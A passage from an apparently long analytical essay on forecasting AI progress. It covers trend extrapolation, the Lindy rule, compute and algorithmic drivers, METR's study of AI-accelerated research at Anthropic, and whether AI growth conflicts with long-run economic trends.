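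Solar module prices also produced a false alarm. They rose for a few years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, and someone testing for a bend in 2008 could have made a good case for one. Nagy and colleagues mention that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and the experts were right. Farmer and Lafond later extended the long-run decline of about 10% a year from 2013, which implied a price of 27 cents a watt by 2024. Chinese factories were by then selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, so the trend had broken, with prices falling faster than it implied.

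Astral Codex Ten also cites the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline leveling off just after the latest data point. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly. But extending a trend can also fail, as it did for world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a superexponential curve that reached infinity on November 13, 2026. The growth rate peaked within a few years of their paper and has since fallen by more than half, and the population was about 8.3 billion when that date came.

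A list of premature predictions of a bend is weak evidence of how often such predictions are wrong, because whoever compiled it was looking only for that kind of error. Someone else could fill a list with failed extrapolations, starting with Intel's and von Foerster's.

### How successive technologies keep a total rising

The air speed record also shows how an overall trend can keep rising after progress in the original technology has slowed. In 1939 a propeller plane flew at 755 km/h. Fifty years later, the fastest piston-engined propeller plane had reached only 850 km/h. But jets took the overall record in 1945, at 976 km/h, and had more than tripled that speed by 1965.

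Ge and colleagues' theorem concerned S-curves that multiply each other. Here, one technology replaces another instead, and the best one at any moment sets the record. The record can stay close to exponential if each technology has a ceiling several times higher than the last and arrives about when its predecessor flattens. Suppose each new technology has four times the ceiling of the old one, which leaves room for two doublings. If a new one arrives every two years, the record doubles once a year on average. If the next one takes six years instead, average growth over those six years is only a third as fast, and most of those years are flat.

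An old technology can regain the lead after a new one overtakes it. LCD screens overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in sharpness in 1996, according to Sood and colleagues, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes and later had to seek a joint venture with Samsung, which had backed LCDs.

This history is a reason not to infer too much from the limits of a current technology. People who study a technology closely can see its limits, but its replacement may not exist yet, so they tend to underestimate how far overall progress can go. But a replacement may not arrive in time. Funding for AI collapsed twice, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Progress stalled on some measures during those periods, though chess programs kept getting stronger throughout.

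### The Lindy rule

Without a suitable study, a forecaster can fall back on the Lindy rule, which uses only a trend's age. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and an observer has come across it at a random moment in its life. Call the share of its life that has already passed f. If the moment is random, f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the trend's total life is t/f. The trend ends within the next s years if t/f is less than t + s, which is the same as f being greater than t/(t + s). Since f is uniform, the probability of that is 1 − t/(t + s), or

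P(ends within s more years) = s/(t + s)

The chance that it lasts at least s more years is t/(t + s). When s equals t, both are one half.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with two geysers. The rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour for a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago, and about a one in 900 million chance for one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula without a random observer. They assume that an event, such as a break in a trend, has a constant but unknown rate λ per year. They choose a starting assumption about λ that does not depend on whether time comes in days or decades, and add one imaginary event to make the mathematics work. After t years without a break, each possible λ has a weight of t·e^(−λt). A trend with rate λ survives another s years with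 probability e^(−λs), and averaging over all rates gives

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

In this derivation, a trend that has lasted a long time probably has a low λ, because trends with a high λ tend to end early. No individual trend becomes sturdier as it ages. Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that the effect can appear even when each thing becomes more fragile with age, as long as the observer is unsure how fragile it was to begin with. Ord also notes that the evidence confirms the effect for only some categories of things.

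Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI progress by dating the current era from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The essay also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, and the average is infinite. Under the rule, half of all seven-year-old trends last at least seven more years, a tenth last at least 63, and a hundredth last at least 693, so the rare long trends raise the average without limit. Cook (2012) explains in *The Lindy effect* that if a trend that has lasted t years has a (t/(t + s))^c chance of lasting s more, the average is finite only when c is greater than 1. The Lindy rule has c equal to 1. With c equal to 2, the average would be seven more years, but the chance of an end within two years would rise from 22% to 40%.

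### From the rule to a forecast

At METR's latest pace, a time horizon of one work-year is about 1.9 years away. The chance that the trend lasts that long depends on when it began.

| Starting point | Age in November 2026 (years) | Chance of lasting 1.9 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition (2012) | 14 | 88% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 7 | 79% |
| The steeper line (2024) | 2.5 | 57% |
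| METR's first publication of the trend (March 2025) | 1.7 | 47% |
| The possible further break at Anthropic (October 2025) | 1.1 | 37% |

(Counting strictly from GPT-2's release in February 2019 gives nearly eight years and 80%.)

The 79% figure is inconsistent because it measures the trend's age from 2019 but takes its deadline from the steeper line that began in 2024. Someone who treats everything since 2019 as a single trend should also use that trend's average pace, about six months per doubling, which puts the work-year 37 months away. The chance that the trend lasts that long is 69%. Using the steeper line for both age and deadline gives 22 months and 57%. A defender of 79% could reply that METR's data show no lasting fall in the growth rate since 2019, and that only a fall would make the forecast too early. But the trend only reached its current pace in 2024, so it could hardly have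 fallen from that pace earlier.

Sevilla and Erdil's version for events that have already happened is a compromise between the two. If a trend has broken n times in a fixed period of t years, the chance of no break in the next s years is (t/(t + s))^(n + 1). With one break in seven years, the chance of no break in the next 1.9 years is 62%. If the further break in late 2025 is real, that chance falls to 49%.

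These figures cover breaks in either direction, and the 2024 break was upward. If the next break were equally likely to go either way, the 38% chance of a break would mean only a 19% chance of a slowdown. Nobody has good evidence for an even split. The closest evidence is from the cost trends, which showed no overall bias for the first 11 years.

A bend would also delay AI's progress to the target but would not necessarily prevent AI from reaching it. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months for 11 months and then returns to doubling every seven months, it would reach one work-year in August 2029 instead of October 2028. The 57% is the chance that the steep line holds until AI reaches the target, and the chance of reaching the target within a few years is higher.

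### Where the Lindy rule can mislead

People rarely notice a trend at a random moment, because a curve attracts attention after it has risen a long way, which may be late in its life. If observers notice a trend only in the second half of its life, f lies between 0.5 and 1, and the chance of an end within s years doubles to 2s/(t + s), for s up to t. For the seven-year-old trend, the chance of lasting another 1.9 years falls from 79% to 57%, and the median remaining life falls from seven years to two years and four months. The air speed record shows how much the moment of observation matters. In 1941 the record had been rising for 35 years, and the rule's median of 35 more was exactly right. In 1976, when the rise had just ended, the rule gave a 1.4% chance that it would end within a year.

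One remedy is to start counting when people first noticed the trend. Nobody chose the data from after March 2025 for being straight, and growth continued faster than METR's original line. However, this remedy discards most of the record, which is why the table gives only 47%.

Survivorship bias is a related problem. The transistor trend is well known because it lasted, and few people remember the trends that ended after five years. The time-horizon chart may have become famous partly because it was straighter than other charts of AI progress, and some of that straightness could be luck. The rule already accounts for the trend having lasted until now, but not for someone having picked it out of many candidates.

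The choice of start date is a worse problem, because the answers in the table range from 37% to 88% and the rule doesn't specify which date to use. A sensible approach is to date the trend from the last change in whatever the forecast depends on. That is 2024 for a forecast that uses a doubling time of 3.6 months. For the vaguer claim that AI will keep improving quickly, 2019 or even 2012 is reasonable.

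A trend's age in doublings may matter more than its age in years if each doubling uses up money, electricity or unexploited ideas. Time horizons have doubled 15.6 times since GPT-2 and are 6.2 doublings short of a work-year, so the same rule gives 71% instead of 79%. Counting in doublings makes no difference for the steeper line, because its doublings have come at a steady pace.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects to the whole approach. It criticizes a rule proposed by the physicist J. Richard Gott, which has the same formula. In 1993, when the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, Gott's rule gave 95% confidence that it would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. That interval is so wide that a correct prediction would be little evidence for the rule. The rule also implies a 10% chance that *Nature* will last at least another 1,107 years, which seems too high for a magazine.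 The paper proposes putting known time scales into the starting assumption. For a journal, these might include how long publishers and scientific institutions tend to survive. Sevilla and Erdil make a similar point about the opposite error. Their imaginary event makes an early break seem too likely when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Some forecasters hold a weak prior in favour of an early bend, meaning that before looking at the details they think a trend is somewhat more likely to flatten soon than late. They reason that a trend growing tenfold a year would reach even a limit a billion times higher than today's level in only nine years. This argument is stronger for AI than for the air speed record, which took 70 years to double six times. The poor record of people who expected solar power to level off counts against it.

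A weak prior should move the odds only a little. If a forecaster multiplies the odds of a bend by 1.5, the 79% chance of no bend falls to 71%, and the 57% chance falls to 47%. Choosing between 2019 and 2024 as the starting date changes the forecast more than that, and so could good evidence about what sustains the trend and how much of that remains.

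## Examining what drives the trend

A forecaster who knows what sustains a trend can adjust the base rate. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the trend is about to bend than if growth will continue. Suppose the base rate gives a 20% chance of a bend before the target date, or odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns that chip factories can't expand as fast as planned, and judges this news three times as likely if a bend is coming as if growth will continue. The odds become 3 to 4, and the chance of a bend rises to about 43%.

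Most obstacles justify a smaller adjustment, because trends that continued usually had visible obstacles too. Solar manufacturers faced expensive materials in the 2000s, but their prices later fell faster than the old trend implied. If obstacles are only 1.2 times as common before a bend as they are when a trend continues, hearing of one raises the chance of a bend from 20% to 23%. To justify a larger adjustment, a forecaster needs to know roughly when a driver will run short and how strongly AI capability depends on it.

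### Five drivers and their limits

Researchers combine computing power and better algorithms into a single measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the computing power therefore has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Spending matters largely because it buys hardware, data because models train on it, and research labour because it produces new methods.

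| Driver | Recent growth per year | How long it could keep this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | Until about 2030 |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | 2.2 times | Perhaps two or three years |
| Text for training | About 2 times, to keep up with computing | Until some time between 2026 and 2032 |
| Research staff | 1.6 times (all staff at OpenAI) | A few years, if they are human |
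| Algorithms | About 3.5 times | Unknown |

The training compute figure is a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. That year, Epoch judged that companies could keep up the pace until about 2030, and that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits. In 2025, two of its researchers argued that growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times.

Money may run short sooner. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier. All except Microsoft now spend more than their operations bring in. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' capital spending equalled 2.3% of American GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 18% in 2029, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy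 much larger.

Investors will also want a return. The Economist, in an article published in Spanish by Infobae as *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026), estimates that AI needs about $3 trillion of revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a conventional return. That is almost a tenth of what employers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pay their workers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

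The figure for text assumes that developers increase model size and training data at the same rate, a common rule of thumb. If computing grows 4.5-fold a year, they need about 2.1 times as much text each year. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text can replace some of it, as can reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. If staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, they rise tenfold in five years, so hiring can't continue at that rate for long.

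Algorithmic progress is the hardest driver to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. It argues that the estimates only appear to agree, because two concern the compute needed to train a model and the other concerns the compute needed to run one. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training compute grows. The other innovations in its experiments together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

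This affects what would happen if hardware stopped growing. At the rates in the table, computing adds 2.2 doublings of effective compute a year and algorithms add 1.8. If algorithms kept improving at that pace without new hardware, effective compute would still grow at 45% of its old rate, and a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double about every 15. If algorithmic gains depend on hardware, the slowdown would be much worse.

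### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the pessimistic side of that question and work out the consequences. Their model starts from two relationships. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much computing researchers have for experiments. Ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve, so a constant amount of experimental computing brings ever slower progress. Once growth has settled down, the growth rate of algorithms is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing, and

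growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + m) · growth of computing

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and m is the percentage growth in algorithms for each 1% growth in experimental compute. The 1 in the bracket is the direct effect of more training compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a 4.5-fold annual rise gives a 2.1-fold rise.

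Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for m, which makes the whole multiplier 0.89. If computing grows 4.5-fold a year, the time horizon grows 3.8-fold and doubles about every six months, close to METR's original trend. If growth in computing halves, the doubling time becomes a little over a year.

The formula holds only if ε stays constant as models grow. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude of computing, but it flattened somewhat at the top. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. The same data imply algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, the figure in the table of drivers, with a 95% interval of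 about 2 to 37.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. Under these projections, a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

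The most questionable assumption is that research labour never limits progress. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more hardware. The result changes little when human staff are added to the model. Halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But the result could change completely if the model included AI researchers whose numbers and skill grow with each new AI model.

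On his blog, joelbkr, Becker now leans towards thinking that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown has much effect. He mentions that some algorithmic progress may not depend on computing, and that AI labour could outweigh the slowdown. The steeper trend also supports his view. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and is based on the assumption that growth in computing, and therefore in the time horizon, halves at the start of 2028.

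| Target | 3.6-month doubling, no slowdown | 3.6-month doubling, slowdown | 7-month doubling, no slowdown | 7-month doubling, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | September 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| Work-year | October 2028 | June 2029 | July 2030 | January 2033 |

On the steep line, AI reaches the work-month before the slowdown begins, and the slowdown delays the work-year by less than a year. On the shallow line, the same slowdown delays the work-year by two and a half years.

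The steep line also conflicts with the model's assumption that computing and time horizons have both grown at constant rates. If the doubling time fell around 2024 without a matching jump in computing, either each unit of computing began to produce more capability or another driver became important.

### METR's study of Anthropic

AI's own contribution to research may be one driver of the trend. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that limits on computing would slow the trend somewhat, and that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once leading time horizons reached tens of hours. When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the longest public horizon was 27 hours.

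METR's team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It examined test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. Its central result is the speed-up mentioned earlier. Since October 2025, Anthropic's progress on its own version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports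 METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure a guess. Zvi quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could account for how long it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously. In informal Slack votes, employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

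METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. The 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80% because METR could publish an estimate and an interval for the first but little of its reasoning for the second.

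### How much help from AI a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have helped researchers by far more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Researchers improve algorithms, which are only part of effective compute. At the growth rates given earlier, hardware adds 2.2 doublings a year and algorithms add 1.8, for a total of 4. For the total to double to 8 with hardware growth unchanged, algorithms would have to add 5.8, about 3.2 times the old rate. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of two to three.

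Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that the speedup would take roughly ten times the labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

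There is little evidence on how much AI helps individual researchers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Under the square-root rule, doubling researchers' output would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by only about 1.2. So either AI raises researchers' output by much more than Kwa's minimum, or something else contributed to the 1.9-fold speed-up.

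### The case for larger inputs

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that computing for experiments made up the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training is only one use of a company's research computing. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of the total. A company whose researchers can suddenly try many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing to test them.

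Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To triple the pace through labour alone, a company would need 7.4 times the labour. If it also triples its research computing, it needs only three times the labour. When both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain under this formula and computing for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half.

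The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find from research spending that progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has also become more expensive, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* They also estimate an economic model of AI improving AI, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar reply to METR, that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

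METR and these critics could both be right. If Anthropic bought the additional computing only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither increase would have happened without AI, and most of the speed-up would be due to AI. But the speed-up still couldn't continue without the computing. A forecaster who accepts METR's 80% but overlooks this would expect too much from AI help once spending on computing slows.

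### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR's result implies startlingly early dates if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's last two years' worth of progress took 12 months. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the following one takes three, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits into a single year. Cotra's more careful version of this naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year.

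Whether progress compounds depends on how much each gain adds to further research. In the version of the computing model that includes labour, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that 10% more research labour eventually yields about 6.4% better algorithms, with computing held fixed. If algorithms that are 1% better supplied exactly 1% more AI labour, each round of improvement would be 0.64 times as large as the last. Progress from this process would die out, with all the rounds together adding up to 2.8 times the first. To keep the rounds from shrinking, a 1% improvement in algorithms would have to supply about 1.6% more labour. This is possible because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run.

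In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam finds a much weaker feedback loop, which would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. When he wrote in September 2026, he saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report weakens that part of his case, but a company can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop, especially if it is also buying more computing power.

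### Causes or straight lines

The blogger Lizka argues that accounts of particular drivers overstate obstacles. This is plausible because today's bottleneck is easy to describe, while the workaround may not exist yet. Consistent with this, Becker helped derive delays of several years from the computing model but later doubted that they would arrive in time to matter. Even with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR kept changing its mind about which bottlenecks were serious.

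Critics answer that there is no reason to expect a trend to last if its cause is unknown. Processor clock speeds support this view, since in 2004 engineers who understood how chips heat up had better grounds for a forecast than anyone who simply extended the past trend. The Lindy rule gives some reason to expect an unexplained trend to continue, but it can't distinguish a trend whose driver is plentiful from one whose driver is nearly exhausted.

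Forecasters should give more weight to an explanation of what drives a trend if it predicts when the trend will change and by how much. The computing model does both, and forecasters can check OpenAI's actual spending against its projection. Its central claim is untested because the slowdown it describes has not happened. The warning that ideas get harder to find includes no date, and it was equally true during the years when the trend line stayed straight.

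Ege Erdil, who helped derive the rule for trend breaks mentioned earlier, argues that extending trends in current abilities misses abilities that do not yet exist. For example, chess programs improved steadily through the 1990s, but an accurate forecast of their ratings would not have helped predict when a computer would write a decent essay. If full automation needs five abilities that AI now lacks, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is only 33%.

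New abilities can also arrive quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that an AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards enormous persistence. METR's trend line also covers a period in which models gained several new abilities, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, so anyone who extends it implicitly assumes that more will come.

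### From drivers to dates

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, five days after METR's report, gave great weight to AI's help with research. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

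Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel hosted on November 27. That is 13 years later than the 2027 forecast, but the gap overstates the disagreement because the forecasts concern different events. An AI that can replace the best AI researchers may not be able to do every other job, so someone could expect that AI in 2027 and full automation much later.

Their probabilities for AI that outperforms human experts are easier to compare. The AI Futures authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In odds, their figures are about two to seven times his, even though his forecast covers an extra year. The disagreement is large, but Erdil still gave a substantial chance of this happening before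 2029, even though his median of 2040 makes it seem far off.

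## Listing the economic trends that would have to break

If AI takes over most work by the 2030s or 2040s, the economy will change enormously. Yet incomes, jobs and interest rates have followed fairly steady trends for decades, and in one case since the nineteenth century. Some critics argue that anyone who extends the AI trend has to explain why all these older trends would break.

### The argument in steps

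Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI capability keeps growing at about its present pace.
2. At some level of capability, AI systems do most paid work.
3. When they do, income growth, employment, labour's share of income, interest rates and energy use all leave their long-run paths.
4. Those paths have lasted far longer than the AI trend.
5. Anyone who trusts the AI line is therefore betting against several older lines at once.

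It isn't clear who first made this argument, and most people who discuss it state only part of it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky describes, in order to oppose it, a version which says that AI that transformed the economy would break a pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it faces a very high burden of proof. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defends a similar argument. It points out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and the internet, and concludes that we should expect AI to be very different only if there is strong evidence for it.

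The closest example of an argument from conflicting trends is a May 2026 comment under the forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. The commenter extrapolates both Anthropic's revenue and the world economy, and finds that they lead to "a logical contradiction". Astral Codex Ten instead places the burden of proof on people who say that AI will stop short of some worrying level, arguing that they should either produce their own model of AI progress or explain why they reject the Lindy rule.

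### How steady the economic trends have been

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr put the growth of American GDP per person at about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024. At that rate income doubles every 37 years, and it rose about 18-fold over the period. The average held through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers.

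Growth is less steady over shorter periods. Income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Wynne and Derr also describe fast productivity growth after the Second World War, two slow decades from the early 1970s, a boom from the mid-1990s and another slow period after the financial crisis of 2007–09. So if nothing fundamental changes, the 1.9% rate is a good guide to growth over the next thirty years, though growth over the next three could be very different.

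| Trend | Record | If AI did most paid work |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person | Up about 1.9% a year since 1870 | Growth of 30% a year or more in the boldest forecasts |
| American unemployment | A little under 6% on average since 1948, with no lasting rise | Far higher, unless people stopped looking for work |
| Labour's share of American income | About 60%, and several points lower than in 2000 | Much lower |
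| Long-term interest rates after inflation | Low, and below 5% for decades in several rich countries | Much higher, on the simplest theory |
| World energy use | Up by just under 2% a year over the past fifty years | Much faster growth, to power computers and robots |

Two of these trends have already broken. Labour's share of income was roughly stable for decades after the Second World War and then began to fall. American energy use per person rose for most of a century, peaked in the 1970s and has since dropped by about a fifth, while income per person has more than doubled. In 1970, a forecaster could have cited a hundred years of data to argue that rising energy use was a law of economic growth.

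One well-known forecast about AI and employment has failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

### Anthropic's revenue and the size of the world economy

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2, 2026. That is about twelvefold growth in a year. Four quarters at the latest level would bring in $68 billion, and *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts world output at $111 trillion. If twelvefold growth continued, revenue would pass today's world output in

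ln(111,000 / 68) / ln(12.1) = 3.0 years

Growth in the latest quarter alone was slower, at about 47%. Repeating that every quarter multiplies revenue by 4.7 a year.

| Annual revenue passes | At twelvefold a year | At 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $6 trillion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $111 trillion (world output) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |

Small corrections to the comparison delay the crossing by only a few months at most. If the world economy grows by 3% or 4% a year, the crossing comes a few weeks later. GDP also leaves out the goods and services that companies buy from each other, and all companies' combined sales are perhaps twice GDP. Doubling the limit delays the crossing by three months on the faster line and five on the slower one. So either Anthropic's revenue growth slows sharply within about five years, or the world economy grows at an unprecedented rate.

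The commenter made the same calculation with earlier figures. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion, and six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion. World output would have to grow by about 70% a year to match that, compared with an average of 3.2% in the 2010s. The commenter then applies the method to Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose revenue has been growing by about 15% a year. At that rate, its revenue would exceed the current size of the American economy in about 60 years, not the 30 given in the comment. The commenter argues that Anthropic's revenue trend is no better as evidence of coming superhuman AI than the sandwich chain's.

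One reply is that Anthropic's revenue partly measures how much useful work AI can do, because customers pay for that work, whereas sandwich sales don't measure anything similar. Another reply is that the conflict with ordinary economic trends comes one to two years before revenue reaches world output. This is based on rough estimates that the world spends about $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it, so about $6 trillion of revenue would correspond to replacing all knowledge work.

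Revenue growth usually slows as a company gets larger. One participant in the discussion quotes data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If Anthropic's growth rate starts at 47% a quarter and falls by a third with each doubling, it will slow to the world economy's pace within about fifty years, and revenue will then be a tenth of world output or less. The slowdown may have begun, since growth in the previous quarter was about 144%.

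A fall in revenue growth would be weak evidence about the time-horizon trend, because competitors could cut prices or customers could be slow to adopt new models while the models themselves improved just as fast. The example shows that one of two particular lines has to break, but to conclude anything about AI capability from it, a forecaster also needs to know how capability turns into revenue.

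### Whether five trends are five pieces of evidence

How much a longer list of trends strengthens the case against the AI line depends on whether the trends would break independently. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of breaking by 2040. If they were independent, the chance of all five breaking would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if a single cause, such as AI doing most paid work, would break all of them together, the chance could be as high as 5%.

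The true figure is probably much closer to 5%, because the five trends are far from independent. Labour's share falls almost automatically if machines do most of the work. In standard economic theory, interest rates depend on expected growth, and energy use tends to rise with output. A critic who has counted income growth therefore adds little by counting the others. The trends aren't completely tied together, though, as the fall in American energy use per person shows.

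The premises rule out accepting both the AI forecast and continued 2% growth, but they don't establish which to reject. Someone confident that growth will stay at 2% can use them to doubt the AI forecast, while someone confident in the AI forecast can use them to conclude that growth will not stay at 2%.

One way to choose is to apply the Lindy rule to both trends. The growth trend is 156 years old, so the rule gives it a 6% chance of breaking within ten years. The AI trend is seven years old, so the rule gives it a 41% chance of lasting ten more. If ten more years of the AI trend would certainly break the growth trend, the two cannot both last the decade. A forecaster then has to remove that combination, which would otherwise have a probability of 0.41 × 0.94, or 39%, and rescale the probabilities of the other combinations so that they add up to one.

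| How continued AI progress affects growth | AI trend lasts ten more years | Growth trend breaks within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The two trends are unrelated | 41% | 6% |
| An even chance that it must break growth | 27% | 7% |
| It certainly must break growth | 4% | 10% |

The probability that the AI trend continues depends much less on how steady the economy has been than on how confident one is that AI on this trend would do most paid work within ten years and that growth would then change. If both are certain to follow from the trend, the long record of steady growth makes the AI forecast very unlikely. If there is a 50% chance that both follow, the AI trend keeps about two-thirds of its original probability.

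The calculation also favours the growth line because it measures a trend's age in years. If age is counted in doublings, the AI trend is better established, since AI time horizons have doubled 15.6 times since 2019 and American income per person has doubled only 4.2 times since 1870.

### Steady growth alongside Moore's law

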